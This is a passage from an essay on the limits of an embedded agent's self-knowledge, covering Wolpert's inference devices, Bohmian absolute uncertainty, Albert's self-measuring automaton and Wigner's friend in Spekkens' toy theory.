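The theorem depends on the rest of the system being able to vary independently of the agent, though Mayburov explains it by the agent's having fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system. Suppose the agent is an endless row of switches and the rest of the system is a lamp. The row alone has as many possible states as the row and lamp together, because we can match each combination with a different row by putting the lamp's setting in front of the original row. The agent still can't tell whether the lamp is on if the lamp could be on or off whatever the row's present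 state.

Breuer's theorem is also limited to the present state. If the switch registers the lamp's state and the lamp then starts to flicker at random, the agent knows the whole system's earlier state but not its present one. Under deterministic laws, an agent that knew the complete earlier state could calculate the present one. So if the agent can't distinguish two present states that could both have come about, it can't always know the complete earlier state either.

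The theorem does not by itself limit an agent's self-knowledge. It concerns a system that includes something besides the agent, and the switch in the example knows its own state perfectly. To get a limit on self-knowledge, we have to apply the argument within the agent, taking the record as the part and the agent's complete state as the whole. If two possible states of the agent share a record, the agent can't tell them apart, which is nearly the definition of a hidden part. Breuer's argument shows that no cleverness can make up for such a gap, but not that an agent must have one.

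The theorem also doesn't imply that any state is inaccessible to every observer. Breuer derives the corollary that an observer can't measure certain quantum correlations between itself and an outside system. This leaves open whether a third party outside both could measure them.

### A question that defeats every device

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, starts from the answers an agent gives. Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws allow. An inference device consists of two functions on U:

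- the set-up, X(u), which covers how someone has configured the device and which question it is to answer
- the answer, Y(u), which is yes or no

Let Γ be any feature of the history that has at least two possible values, such as tomorrow's weather. The device infers Γ if, for each possible value γ, there is a set-up x such that in every history with X = x,

Y = yes exactly when Γ = γ.

A device that infers the weather has one set-up that makes it answer "Will it rain?" correctly, another for "Will it snow?" and so on. Wolpert argues that observation, prediction, memory and control all share this structure.

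In a later paper, Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example with only three histories:

| History | Set-up | Answer | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | 1 |
| b | 2 | no | 1 |
| c | 1 | no | 2 |

With set-up 1, the device correctly answers "Is Γ equal to 1?" With set-up 2, it correctly answers no to "Is Γ equal to 2?", but only because set-up 2 occurs only when Γ is 1. The definition counts even an answer that is right by accident. This makes the impossibility results stronger, since they also cover any stricter definition.

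No device can infer its own answer. To do so, it would need a set-up for the question "Is your answer no?" In any history with that set-up, its answer would be yes exactly when it was no, so no such history can exist. Every device therefore fails to infer at least one feature of its universe.

A question doesn't have to mention the device for the device to be unable to answer it correctly. Suppose someone wires a lamp to light at noon if the device answers no at eleven o'clock, and to stay dark if it answers yes. The device can't correctly answer the question "Will the lamp be lit at noon?" Wolpert describes a general way to construct such a question in a deterministic universe, which is to take all the states in which the device answers yes, follow them forward to noon, and ask whether the universe will then be outside the resulting set.

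More time or computing power won't help the device, and neither will loading the correct answer into it beforehand. The limit holds whether the event comes before or after the answer. Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong, in a limited sense, to think that an intellect with enough knowledge of the present could predict the whole future, because no intellect that is part of the universe could do so reliably.

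The feature the device fails to infer is its own answer, which may be the easiest part of its state to read, so this tells us almost nothing about its hidden state. If the device answers yes to "Is your answer no?", an agent with that answer in its record knows that the answer was yes and that the correct answer was no. The device can't express this information in the answer itself, where the question requires it.

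A device can infer its own hidden momentum without conflicting with the theorem. For example, suppose the drifting pointer on the three-valued grid starts at position 0 and has a dial for choosing a question and a light for answering it. After one step of drift, the pointer's position equals its momentum, so if the question is "Is your momentum 2?", the light can show yes when the position is 2 and no otherwise. Wolpert also proves that for any feature there is some device that infers it, although his devices are abstract pairs of functions and may not correspond to anything we could build.

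This theorem is only loosely comparable to the uncertainty principle, although Wolpert suggests viewing his results as a non-quantum "uncertainty principle". The uncertainty principle and the knowledge-balance limit both restrict knowledge of particular physical quantities, such as position and momentum together. Wolpert's argument restricts only knowledge of the answer itself and of whatever depends on it in the same way.

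### Two devices that watch each other

A second device can sometimes infer what the first one can't. But Wolpert shows that two devices can't both infer each other's answers if every set-up of one can occur with every set-up of the other.

Suppose we ask Bob whether Alice's answer is yes, and at the same time ask Alice whether Bob's answer is no. If Bob correctly answers yes, Alice has answered yes, and she is wrong. If Bob correctly answers no, Alice has answered no, and she is still wrong.

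The general proof has the same form. Bob can infer Alice's answer only if he has a set-up in which his answer always matches hers, and Alice can infer Bob's only if she has a set-up in which her answer is always the opposite of his. Because the set-ups are independent, some history contains both, and in that history the two answers would have to be both the same and different.

Wolpert illustrates this with a grid in which each cell holds a purple and a yellow particle, and each particle's spin points up or down. The purple device's set-up is the row and its answer is the purple spin. The yellow device's set-up is the column and its answer is the yellow spin. The purple device can infer the yellow one if the grid has a row where the two spins always match and a row where they never do:

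| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Same | Same |
| Row 2 | Opposite | Opposite |

For the yellow device to infer the purple one, there would also have to be a column where the spins always match. But every column crosses row 2, where the spins are opposite. Adding more rows or columns doesn't change this.

Suppose an agent tries to know itself completely by dividing itself into two modules that monitor each other. Under the theorem, one module can infer the other's answers without error, but they cannot both do so if each can receive any question regardless of what the other receives. In the 2017 paper, Wolpert states that three modules can each infer the next in a circle if every pair of set-ups is independent, but not under the stronger condition that every combination of all three set-ups is possible.

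The earlier example in which two pointers measured each other's momentum is not a counterexample. Each pointer registered a momentum that the other already had, and neither had to register the other's reading, so the contradiction between Alice and Bob doesn't arise.

### From inference to knowledge

So far an agent has counted as knowing whatever its record and background knowledge entail. Wolpert objects to such definitions. An agent told the product of two huge primes counts as knowing the primes, even if it cannot calculate them. A rock on the moon could count as knowing whether it is in sunlight, because its temperature depends on sunlight.

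In the 2017 paper, Wolpert therefore ties knowledge to the ability to answer questions. Someone who knows that the sky is blue can answer yes to "Is it blue?" and no to "Is it green?" Inference alone is not enough for knowledge, because a device can meet the definition of inference by only ever correctly answering no. Wolpert also requires that the device be able to answer yes. On his account, an agent may know A, and know that A implies B, without knowing B.

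By this standard, an agent may know less about itself than its record entails, but the standard doesn't make anything knowable that wasn't already. If the record and background knowledge are consistent with more than one value of a hidden variable, an answer based on them will be the same for each of those values, and so wrong for at least one.

### Expressing and certifying one's own properties

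Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, uses Cantor's theorem that every set has more subsets than members. If we treat a system's property as a set of its states, the three-valued pointer has nine states and 2⁹ = 512 properties, so it can't express each property with a separate state. Svozil concludes that no system with more than one property can express all of its own properties from within.

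This is a limit on expression, and it is compatible with complete self-knowledge. If the pointer's record were the agent's entire state, the agent would know which of the nine states it was in, and therefore whether it had each of the 512 properties.

Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, argues for the stronger conclusion that no observer can perfectly observe its own state. The argument concerns classical properties, for which a test has a predetermined answer. An observer perfectly observes such a property if it gives the right answer whatever state the observed system is in. Aerts also requires that a perfect observer be able to test for the opposite property by swapping yes and no.

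If an observer can perfectly observe some classical property of itself, then being a perfect observer of that property is another of its classical properties. Aerts argues that the observer can't perfectly observe this second property. In a state where its yes and no answers are swapped, it would have to answer no, meaning that it isn't a perfect observer. But that answer would be a perfect observation, so it should have been yes. Aerts identifies a state with the collection of properties a system has in that state, so an observer that can't perfectly observe one of its own properties can't observe its whole state.

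The swap seems to be the weak point. After the observer swaps yes and no, "yes" means that the property is absent. The contradiction appears only if we interpret the answers before and after the swap the same way. An observer that kept track of which question it was answering might avoid the contradiction.

Even if the argument works, it shows that an observer can't determine its own reliability, not that it can't determine a quantity like momentum. Aerts accepts that real observers can be right about many properties with high probability, but they can't observe whether a given observation was perfect. A second observer could check the first, but would then need checking as well.

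### Can a system test a model of itself?

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) make broader claims in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*. They divide a finite universe into a system S and its environment E, which interact weakly and are not entangled, so each has its own internal state. The interaction then works like a boundary of N quantum bits that each side alternately writes and reads. Everything S learns about E has to pass through these bits.

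S also needs a standard for interpreting the bits, as someone measuring a length needs a ruler. A standard that is physically present in S is a quantum reference frame. Implementing a frame Q that reads m of the boundary bits uses some of S's internal degrees of freedom, and more than m of them for any frame of interest.

According to their theorem, S can't use Q to determine any of the following:

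- the number of degrees of freedom that implement Q, the number of bits Q reads, or the complete function from Q's inputs to its outputs
- the same facts about any other frame in S
- the size or function of any frame in another system

If S consists of two components, neither can determine the size or function of a frame in the other.

Fields and colleagues start the proof by arguing that Q has too few bits to count its internal degrees of freedom, because it reads only m bits and has more than m degrees of freedom. The other parts of the theorem follow because Q can't read all the bits that another frame reads, and because S can't look inside a system on the far side of a boundary.

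Fields and colleagues conclude that a system can neither build a model of itself from its own observations nor test one against them. They don't deny that a system can have such a model or that it can be useful, but they conclude that it can only be a heuristic that the system learns under supervision from its environment. Adding a component to monitor the rest doesn't help, because the monitor still observes the other components across a boundary. They regard self-knowledge as "fundamentally confabulatory", in humans and in every other system.

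The counting argument seems to support only the weaker claim that Q can't read all of its own parts at once. An agent needs a thousand bits to read a thousand two-valued parts separately, but only ten to store the number 1000.

For classical systems, Fields and colleagues appeal instead to Moore's theorem about completely unknown machines. The theorem has less force against an agent that knows an upper limit on its own size, because that limit rules out the larger machines the theorem relies on. They also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can work out what function an arbitrary program computes. But Rice's theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory, and the systems in their own theorem are finite. A large enough computer could list everything a finite system does, although the system itself might not have enough memory to store the list.

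The claim about testing is also too strong. Suppose an agent's model of itself implies that it started at position 0 and is drifting with momentum 1. After one step it should be at position 1. If it reads 2, at least part of the model is wrong. An agent can therefore refute some models of itself from its own readings. But passing such tests can't show that a model is complete, and Moore's argument does support that conclusion for an agent with no prior knowledge of its mechanism.

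One of their examples is an artificial neural network, which they argue can't represent whether it is in training or in use, although an outsider could tell from its outputs. In their view, feeding this information to the network would make no difference, because the value would be constant within each mode. But the value would differ between the two modes, so the network could use it to tell them apart.

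The theorem doesn't depend on the internal dynamics of S, but it assumes quantum theory and a boundary without entanglement. Fields and colleagues also ask a different question, whether a system can discover its own mechanism. The pointer already knows its mechanism, since the laws are part of its background knowledge, but it doesn't know the present value of its momentum.

### Forecasts that their subject can read

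Predicting one's own behavior raises a separate difficulty, which the philosopher Karl Popper and the neuroscientist Donald MacKay discussed in the mid-twentieth century. Suppose a woman is choosing between tea and coffee, and a scientist correctly predicts that she will have tea. If she reads the forecast and likes to be contrary, she may have coffee. MacKay emphasized that a forecast can be correct while its subject is unaware of it but become wrong once the subject believes it. More recently, the philosopher Jenann Ismael asked what would happen if Laplace's all-knowing intellect had to reveal its forecast to a machine built to defy it.

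Let g(f) be what the subject does after reading the forecast f. A forecast that the subject reads comes true only if

g(f) = f.

For the contrary woman, g(tea) is coffee and g(coffee) is tea, so no forecast works. But if a man responds to the forecast that he will save f dollars by saving 60 − f/2, the forecast of 40 comes true, because 60 − 20 = 40. A forecaster who knows how he responds can allow for the forecast's effect. Wolpert objects similarly to an earlier informal argument that no prediction can allow for its subject's learning of it, a claim he says control theory refutes. So whether a forecast makes itself false depends on the dynamics, which determine how its subject responds.

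The difficulty concerns future acts because the act comes after the forecast and can depend on it. A hidden variable already has its value when the agent receives a report about it. If someone tells an agent that its momentum at noon was 2, the agent may change its momentum in response, and even delivering the message may disturb it, but neither changes what the momentum was at noon.

A report to an agent about its current beliefs can make itself false. For example, "You have no record of this sentence" becomes false when the agent records it. But this problem concerns the agent's records, not the part of its state that it cannot read directly.

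### Why the laws still matter

Arguments that don't depend on the laws can't establish whether an agent can learn its momentum. For example, two worlds could each contain a pointer on the three-valued grid, with position 0 and an unknown momentum. The pointer drifts in one world, and its state never changes in the other. In both worlds, the agent can't infer its own answer in Wolpert's sense and has too few states to express all of its properties.

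But the agent in the first world can work out its momentum after one step, while the agent in the second never can. Breuer's argument, applied to the record, has proper inclusion as its premise, and this holds at the start in both worlds. In the first world, the drift then gives each possible state its own record, which makes the premise false. In the second world, the premise remains true. The argument is valid under any laws, but the laws determine when its premise is true.

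The laws also determine which quantities an agent cannot learn. In nomic toy theory, an agent can learn the separation of two particles together with their total momentum, but not one particle's position together with its momentum. The definition of an inference device does not distinguish these two pairs. Distinguishing them requires Poisson brackets, and therefore laws of a particular kind.

The agent may also be able to learn later what it cannot learn now, as happened with the momentum of the weight on a spring. But a device cannot correctly answer the question "Is your answer to this question no?", whatever the laws are and however long it waits.

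## What can an observer in a quantum world know about itself?

The agents discussed so far live in classical worlds, where every particle has both a position and a momentum. Physicists disagree about whether an agent in a quantum world has a hidden part of this kind. Textbooks describe a quantum system by its wave function, which gives the probability of each possible measurement result, and many physicists take this description to be complete. On that view, a particle may have no exact position until somebody measures it, in which case there is no exact position for the agent to learn.

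Bohmian mechanics, which Louis de Broglie proposed in the 1920s and David Bohm developed in 1952, gives every particle a definite position at all times, including the particles in the observer. As with the pointer's momentum, we can ask whether the laws let an agent learn these positions.

### Positions that no record reveals

In Bohmian mechanics, a particle's velocity depends on the wave function and on where all the particles are at that moment. For particle k, with mass mₖ,

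velocity of k = (ħ/mₖ) Im(∇ₖΨ/Ψ)

Here Ψ is the wave function of the universe, ħ is a constant of nature, and we evaluate the right-hand side at the particles' actual positions. The wave function changes according to the Schrödinger equation, the standard law of quantum mechanics. Neither law contains any randomness.

Dürr, Goldstein and Zanghí, in *Quantum Equilibrium and the Origin of Absolute Uncertainty* (1992), argue that an observer inside such a universe still can't know more about a system's positions than the quantum probabilities. They call this absolute uncertainty, and they claim that no improvement in technology could reduce it. Their argument relies on an initial condition, the law and an assumption about records:

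- At the beginning, the probability of each arrangement of the universe's particles is |Ψ|². There is only one universe, so they interpret this as a claim about typical universes. The conclusions hold for the overwhelming majority of starting arrangements, as weighted by |Ψ|², and a few arrangements would lead to different statistics.
- The law moves the particles in such a way that if the probabilities equal |Ψ|² at one time, they equal |Ψ|² at every later time.
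- Whatever an observer knows about a system is stored outside that system, in the positions of particles in brains, notebooks and instruments.

Now divide all the particles into a system, with positions X, and its environment, with positions Y. If we knew Ψ and the exact position of everything in the environment, the probability that the system is at x would be proportional to |Ψ(x, Y)|². With the actual Y filled in, Ψ(x, Y) depends only on x, and it serves as the system's own wave function ψ(x). So

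P(X = x, given Y) ∝ |ψ(x)|²

The observer's records are part of Y. Since even complete knowledge of Y gives only |ψ|², the records can't give anything more precise.

Dürr and colleagues argue that ψ both summarizes what someone knows about a system and guides its particles. This is their reply to the objection that the result is a trick, since we can condition any probability distribution on part of the world. A narrow ψ soon spreads out, so an observer who knows exactly where a particle is now can't know well where it will be later. Dürr and colleagues derive the usual uncertainty relations from ψ's two roles.

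As in Heisenberg's example, the limit doesn't apply to knowledge of the past. An observer can prepare a system with a known, spread-out wave function and then measure its position. The observer then knows both the wave function and the position the system had before the measurement. But the measurement gives the system a new, narrower wave function, and the observer's knowledge of the present position again matches |ψ|².

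### What if the positions started out differently?

In 1991 the physicist Antony Valentini proposed that the |Ψ|² probabilities are a kind of equilibrium, which the universe could have reached as a gas reaches a uniform temperature. If some particles were still out of equilibrium, an agent could use them to get past the limit. Valentini later analyzed the following kind of measurement.

Suppose an interaction moves a pointer by the object's position x, as in the toy theory. The object's wave function is 1 unit wide and the pointer's is 1,000 units wide. Moving the pointer's wave function by up to 1 unit barely changes it, so the interaction hardly changes the object's wave function. In equilibrium, however, the pointer could have started anywhere in a range of about 1,000 units, so its final position reveals almost nothing about x.

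Now suppose the agent has pointers with the same broad wave functions but knows that their actual positions all start within 0.001 of zero. The final reading then gives x to within 0.001 while the object's wave function is still about 1 unit wide, so the agent knows the object's position about a thousand times more precisely than |ψ|² permits.

The agent gains a better ready state here. In equilibrium, an agent can know a pointer's position to within 0.001 only if the pointer's wave function is that narrow, and a measurement with such a pointer would shrink the object's wave function to the same width. The classical theory left open why agents could get partial ready states but nothing close to complete ones. In a Bohmian universe in equilibrium, the reason is that no better ready states exist.

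Knowledge still requires some departure from equilibrium. Dürr and colleagues point out that in complete thermal equilibrium, separate systems would be almost independent, so none could serve as a record of another. In their account, the wave function of the universe is far from equilibrium, which makes records possible, while the positions are in equilibrium relative to the wave function. They compare devices that would reveal more about the positions than this equilibrium allows to perpetual motion machines. They wrote that they had no idea how a universe whose positions were out of equilibrium would behave, but that all evidence for the usual quantum predictions is evidence that our universe is not like that.

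### Does a record have to consist of positions?

In *A disputable assumption behind the empirical equivalence*, Manero, Muciño and Okon (2025) accept the probability formula but reject the assumption about records. They argue that the dynamics should determine which features of a device can carry information. In Newtonian mechanics we can safely assume that records consist of positions, because a speedometer can turn a car's velocity into the position of a needle. They deny that this works in general in Bohmian mechanics.

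Their example has two particles. The wave function is an equal combination of two possibilities:

- the first particle is near a, and the second is moving to the right
- the first particle is near −a, and the second is moving to the left

At this moment, the second particle's position gives no information about where the first one is, so an observer who knows only that position must give each possibility a probability of 1/2. The second particle's velocity would show which possibility is correct, but the observer can't calculate it from the second particle's position alone, because the guiding law makes it depend on the first particle's position too. If a velocity could be a record, an agent could therefore know more about the first particle's position than the probabilities given by |ψ|².

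Dürr and colleagues had anticipated this objection in a footnote. They argued that information is nearly always stored in positions, such as the connections between brain cells, and that any velocity difference that matters soon produces a difference in position. They added that people need to be able to communicate what they know. Manero and colleagues answer that FM radio encodes information in frequencies, that perception may depend on brain processes over time rather than on the brain's state at an instant, and that some velocity patterns never become position patterns.

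Manero and colleagues support this last claim with a later theorem by Dürr and colleagues, who defend absolute uncertainty. By this theorem, a device that records its results in positions can't measure a quantity if the quantity can have a value under the wave function ψ₁ + ψ₂ that it can't have under ψ₁ or ψ₂ alone. Any wave function is the sum of a real part and an imaginary part, and under either part alone the guiding law makes every velocity zero. So no such device can measure velocity in general. Defenders of absolute uncertainty conclude from this that velocities are hidden, while Manero and colleagues conclude that positions can't record everything.

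In the two-particle example, though, the difference in velocity becomes a difference in position. The second particle moves right or left, and its position soon shows which possibility was real. By then the first particle's wave function has also changed and is concentrated near a or near −a. The observer now knows both where the first particle was and where it is, without exceeding the limit. The remaining dispute is whether an agent could have known this earlier, when only the velocity differed.

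Such knowledge would at least be hard to use. In Bohmian mechanics, the wave function and the positions at one time determine everything that happens later. An agent's velocity record could therefore influence what the agent says or does only by first affecting some positions. Manero and colleagues accept that in a Bohmian universe some facts could be knowable but impossible to communicate through positions. They call this bizarre and consider it a problem for the theory, not a reason to restrict what counts as a record.

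If they are right, an observer could also tell which path a particle took in a two-path experiment, and the usual proof that Bohmian mechanics rules out faster-than-light signals would fail. Some papers still defend the standard view. *Position Measurements and the Empirical Status of Particles in Bohmian Mechanics* (2019), for example, holds that all relevant empirical results follow from an analysis of how the particles move. *Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) states absolute uncertainty only on the condition that observers gather information through positions at an instant.

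### The observer's own particles

Dürr and colleagues state their limit for systems that don't include the observer. In an appendix they add that we may know more than |ψ|² about positions "when we ourselves are part of the system".

The philosopher Shan Gao makes a similar point in *The measurement problem revisited* (2020). If an observer's mental state depends on the positions of the particles in her brain, she can in principle know those positions more accurately than her brain's wave function specifies. *Some remarks on the mentalistic reformulation of the measurement problem* (2019), a reply to an earlier version of the argument, objects that her mental state depends on large-scale facts such as where a pointer points, so there is no reason to think that seeing a pointer lets her know particle positions more precisely than the wave function's probability distribution, |ψ|², specifies.

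Both can be right, because they are about different parts of the observer. Suppose a particle in an agent's memory is on the left or the right, and the agent's wave function gives each side a probability of 1/2. If the particle's side is itself the agent's record, the agent has direct access to it and so knows more than its wave function specifies. For the positions the agent can't read, we can draw the line between system and environment inside the agent, with its hidden particles as the system and everything else, including its record, as their environment. The formula then applies as before. If records consist of positions, a Bohmian agent can't know its hidden positions more precisely than the wave function of its hidden part allows.

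### An automaton that predicts two incompatible quantities

Bohmian mechanics limits what an agent can find out about its own particles. But the philosopher David Albert argued in 1983 that, under quantum theory, an automaton can correctly predict a combination of facts about itself that no other observer could.

Two quantities, such as position and momentum, are incompatible if measuring one generally disturbs the other. Normally, nobody can be certain of the results of measuring both. In *The Gödelizing Quantum-Mechanical Automata*, Yurov sets out the steps of Albert's construction, which can be followed using a simple case.

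The object has a quantity Z that can be 0 or 1, and the automaton has a memory cell that starts blank. We write |0⟩|0⟩ for the state in which the object and the memory cell are both 0.

1. The object starts in an equal combination of its two possibilities, (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2.
2. The automaton measures Z and stores the result in its memory cell. If this obeys the Schrödinger equation like any other process, the object and the cell end up in the joint state Φ = (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2.
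3. Let D be a yes/no quantity of the object and the cell together. Its value is certain to be yes in the state Φ, and certain to be no in any state orthogonal to Φ. D is incompatible with Z.
4. The automaton measures D and stores the result in a second cell. The result is certain to be yes, so the measurement leaves Φ unchanged.

The automaton now has correct values for Z in its first cell and D in its second. In each term of Φ, the first cell matches the object, and anyone who measures D will find yes. D is partly about the automaton, because it concerns the automaton's memory of Z.

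An outside observer who tries to do the same thing fails, because learning Z brings a new system into the superposition:

| Who has a record of Z? | Joint state | Chance that D is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the automaton | (\|0⟩\|0⟩ + \|1⟩\|1⟩)/√2 | 100% |
| The automaton and an outside observer | (\|0⟩\|0⟩\|0⟩ + \|1⟩\|1⟩\|1⟩)/√2 | 50% |

The third entry in each term of the second state is the outside observer's record. This record isn't part of what D describes, and it destroys the relation between the two terms that D depends on. The automaton's record leaves that relation intact because it is part of what D describes.

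The mathematics resembles the cancellations in the toy theory. For an outside observer, the error in a prediction of Z and the error in a prediction of D are incompatible quantities, so they can't both be certain to be zero. The automaton's error about Z is the difference between its memory cell and the object. The cell and the object are each incompatible with D, but the incompatibilities cancel in the difference, which is therefore compatible with D.

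An outsider can check that the automaton is right on both counts by measuring whether the cell and the object agree, without finding out which value they have, and then measuring D. But if the automaton tells anyone whether its record is 0 or 1, the chance that measuring D gives yes falls to 50%. The same happens if the automaton copies the record into one of its own spare cells, unless we redefine D to include that cell.

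This doesn't contradict Breuer's theorem that an observer can't distinguish all the states of a system containing it. D describes the first cell but not the second, where the automaton stores the result.

Yurov also argues that such an automaton can "understand" a mathematical statement that its own formal system can't prove. He concedes that his argument is far from a rigorous proof. It also relies on treating provability as a measurable quantity, an assumption that Albert's construction doesn't need.

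### Does the automaton know both values?

The physicist Asher Peres replied to Albert in 1984. A letter in *Notes on a Paulian Idea*, a collection of correspondence about quantum theory, quotes Peres's criticism of theorists who think that irreversibility isn't fundamental. If it is fundamental, we could object that a measurement is complete only when nobody can undo it. Measuring D requires being able to bring the two terms of Φ back together, so step 2 was still reversible and the automaton hadn't yet measured Z. Whether this refutes Albert depends on whether irreversibility is a matter of principle or only of practical difficulty. In practice, nobody could measure D for a memory made of a great many particles.

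Measuring D can also change the automaton's record of Z. *Quantum Measurement, a coherent description* proves that if an observer has two pointers, and a measurement with the second leaves the first pointer's record intact, the quantity measured must be compatible with that record. D isn't compatible with the record of Z. If the object and the first cell were both definitely 0, measuring D would leave the cell at 1 half the time. So after step 4 the automaton can be sure that its first cell matches the object now, but not that the cell contains the same number as before.

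The automaton can avoid this problem by skipping step 4. If its background knowledge includes the object's starting state and the interaction, it can calculate that D is yes without measuring anything. Its record of Z then stays as it was until someone else measures D.

*Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement* (1998) accepts that we could predict and measure the values of two incompatible quantities in this way, but denies that we could know both at once. Whether there are two values to know depends on the interpretation of quantum theory:

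| Interpretation | Is the memory cell definitely 0 or 1? | Is D certain to be yes? |
|---|---|---|
| The automaton's measurement collapses the wave function to one term | Yes | No, the chance is 50% |
| Many worlds, in which both terms are equally real | Yes, within each branch | Yes |
| Bohmian mechanics, with the memory stored in positions | Yes | Yes |

If the automaton's measurement causes a collapse, Albert's argument fails at step 2. In Bohmian mechanics, the automaton knows both values in the sense used so far, since its record and background knowledge entail them.

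### Can another observer supply what is missing?

Albert's automaton is in the same position as the friend in a thought experiment by the physicist Eugene Wigner. The friend, Alice, measures an object in a sealed laboratory and sees a definite result. Wigner, who is outside, describes Alice's memory and the object by the joint state Φ. He can be certain of D, and Alice has a record of Z. They cannot pool this knowledge, because D is no longer certain for either of them as soon as Alice tells Wigner her result.

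Hausmann, Nurgalieva and del Rio's *Toys can't play* builds the same experiment in Spekkens' toy theory, where we can see what happens to the hidden variables. The object and Alice's memory each have a position and a momentum that can be 0 or 1, with addition modulo 2. At the start, the object's momentum and the memory's position are 0, while the object's position and the memory's momentum are unknown. After Alice measures the object's position, the memory's position equals the object's, and the object's momentum equals the memory's.

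Wigner knows these two equalities but not the individual values. Alice reads her memory's position and so knows the object's position. Hausmann and colleagues explain that Wigner's and Alice's descriptions don't conflict, because they are different states of knowledge about the same underlying state. Under the knowledge-balance limit, an observer can have maximal knowledge of the parts or of how they are related, but not both.

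If we replace this postulate with the definition of knowledge used in nomic toy theory, Alice can know more than either description contains. This extension is original to this reference. If her background knowledge includes how the experiment started, she knows both positions and, like Wigner, knows that the object's momentum equals her own hidden momentum. She therefore knows three independent facts about the pair of systems, while an outside observer could know at most two. This makes her a classical counterpart of Albert's automaton.

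The toy theory also explains why Alice can't share her advantage. To learn her result, Wigner has to copy the position of her memory into his own, which changes her memory's momentum by the hidden momentum of his. The two momenta that were equal before may now differ. Wigner learns the position, but neither he nor Alice still knows whether the momenta are equal. Another observer can help an agent only by interacting with it, and this changes what the agent was trying to keep.

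### What agents in the toy theory can't do

Hausmann and colleagues prove that when an agent in Spekkens' theory chooses which state to prepare based on what it has learned, any two states it might prepare must be either identical or perfectly distinguishable.

In the toy theory, for example, an agent can't prepare a system with position 0 if its record is 0 and momentum 0 if its record is 1, though a quantum agent can easily do the equivalent. The record r, position q and momentum p would have to satisfy (1 − r)q + rp = 0, which contains products of variables, and the theory's linear laws can't produce such a relation. An agent in the toy theory can, however, prepare position 0 if r is 0 and position 1 if r is 1, because that only requires q = r, which is linear.

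Forgetting is also restricted. For an agent with a physical memory, forgetting is an interaction between the memory and its surroundings. In one example, an agent stores facts about two systems in two memory cells, and the second cell then swaps states with a completely random environment. The agent loses its knowledge of the second system but keeps its knowledge of the first. But the agent can't become unsure whether a system was prepared with position 0 or with momentum 0. It also can't come to believe that the position is 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3.

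This seems too strict an account of uncertainty, since a person in a world like this could surely be two-thirds confident of something. Hausmann and colleagues report that Spekkens and others were working on adding ordinary probabilities to the theory, and they suggest relaxing the restriction in future work. The result on conditional preparation is more informative about physical agents, because it concerns what an agent can do as well as how we describe its ignorance.

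Agents in the toy theory have one advantage over quantum agents. They can reason about each other without contradiction, at least in an experiment where quantum agents cannot. Daniela Frauchiger and Renato Renner designed this experiment in 2018. Alice and Bob each measure one of two entangled systems. Ursula then measures Alice's whole laboratory, including Alice's memory, and Wigner measures Bob's. Sometimes Ursula and Wigner both get the result "ok". They can then infer from these results that Bob got 1, from Bob's result that Alice got 1, and from Alice's result that Wigner was certain to get "fail", which contradicts the "ok" he got.

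Hausmann and colleagues prove that this contradiction can't arise in the toy theory, whatever the starting state, the measurements or the number of values each variable can take. This is partly because the theory's hidden state fixes the result of every possible measurement, so a chain of correct inferences describes a single state of affairs and can't end in a contradiction. Quantum theory is contextual, meaning that it doesn't allow every result to be fixed independently of what else is measured. Hausmann and colleagues conjecture that the contradictions come from contextuality. They model an agent as just one memory register that holds its result, and they don't claim that this covers every kind of agent.

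These results don't carry over directly to quantum agents, because the toy theory isn't an interpretation of quantum theory and fails to reproduce some quantum predictions.

### Foresight that an agent can't share

Fankhauser, in *Epistemic Boundaries and Quantum Uncertainty* (2024), asks a more general question without assuming Bohmian mechanics. Could a theory beyond quantum theory let some observer predict measurement results better than the quantum probabilities, if the results still matched those probabilities on average? He argues that three things can't all hold:

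- Some observer has such a predictive advantage.
- Nobody can send signals faster than light.
- Measurement results have well-defined values for all observers, who can reliably report them to one another.

Bell's theorem shows why perfect prediction of quantum measurements would make signalling possible. Suppose Alice and Bob share many pairs of entangled particles, and Bob has information that determines in advance the result of every measurement on either particle. Bell proved that such results can't match the quantum predictions unless some result on one side depends on which measurement is made on the other. If Bob's results depend on Alice's choice, he can compare them with his information to find out what she chose, however far away she is. If her results depend on his choice, she could do the same with a copy of the information. Fankhauser argues that even a slight predictive advantage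 would make signalling possible.

This fits what we saw in Bohmian mechanics. An agent with either Valentini's out-of-equilibrium pointers or the velocity records that Manero and colleagues describe would have a predictive advantage over ordinary observers. In both cases, we would lose the protection against faster-than-light signals. Someone who thinks such signals are impossible therefore has a reason to expect absolute uncertainty to hold, whatever records are made of.

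Fankhauser finds, however, that if observers can't reliably report their results to one another, one of them could have a predictive advantage without making signals possible. The advantage would be subjective, and what he calls an epistemic boundary would separate that observer from the others. Whether this is possible depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. In Bohmian mechanics, a result stored in the positions of particles has the same value for everyone, while in some other interpretations a result can be a fact for one observer and not for another.

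An agent with the subjective predictive advantage that Fankhauser describes would know more about a future result than quantum theory allows, but would have no reliable way to prove it to anyone else. Albert's automaton also loses something when it reports its result, but it doesn't have this advantage. Its record of Z comes from an ordinary measurement, and anyone who asks for it can predict Z equally well. The automaton can't pass on the combination of Z and D.

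## How should an agent model itself and choose when part of it is hidden?

An embedded agent that can't read all of itself still has to make plans, and these depend partly on what it expects itself to do. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys what makes this hard. It contrasts such an agent with someone playing a video game, who could in principle hold the whole game in mind and never has to think about their own brain. An embedded agent is part of the world it is trying to understand, so a complete model of that world would have to include a complete model of the agent, which would take up as much room as the agent does and so could not fit inside it.

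A Bayesian reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses about the world and drops those that the evidence contradicts. Even if none of the hypotheses that fit inside the agent is exactly true, its predictions can be worse than those of any hypothesis it considers by at most a fixed amount, which depends on how probable it thought that hypothesis at the start. But its probabilities may swing back and forth forever, and its estimates of variables it doesn't observe, including its own hidden ones if it models itself, may be badly wrong.

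### Can't a program contain its own code?

Programmers know how to write a program that prints its own source code, called a quine, and such a program seems to fit inside its own head quite easily. The trick also works in English. Consider this instruction:

Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

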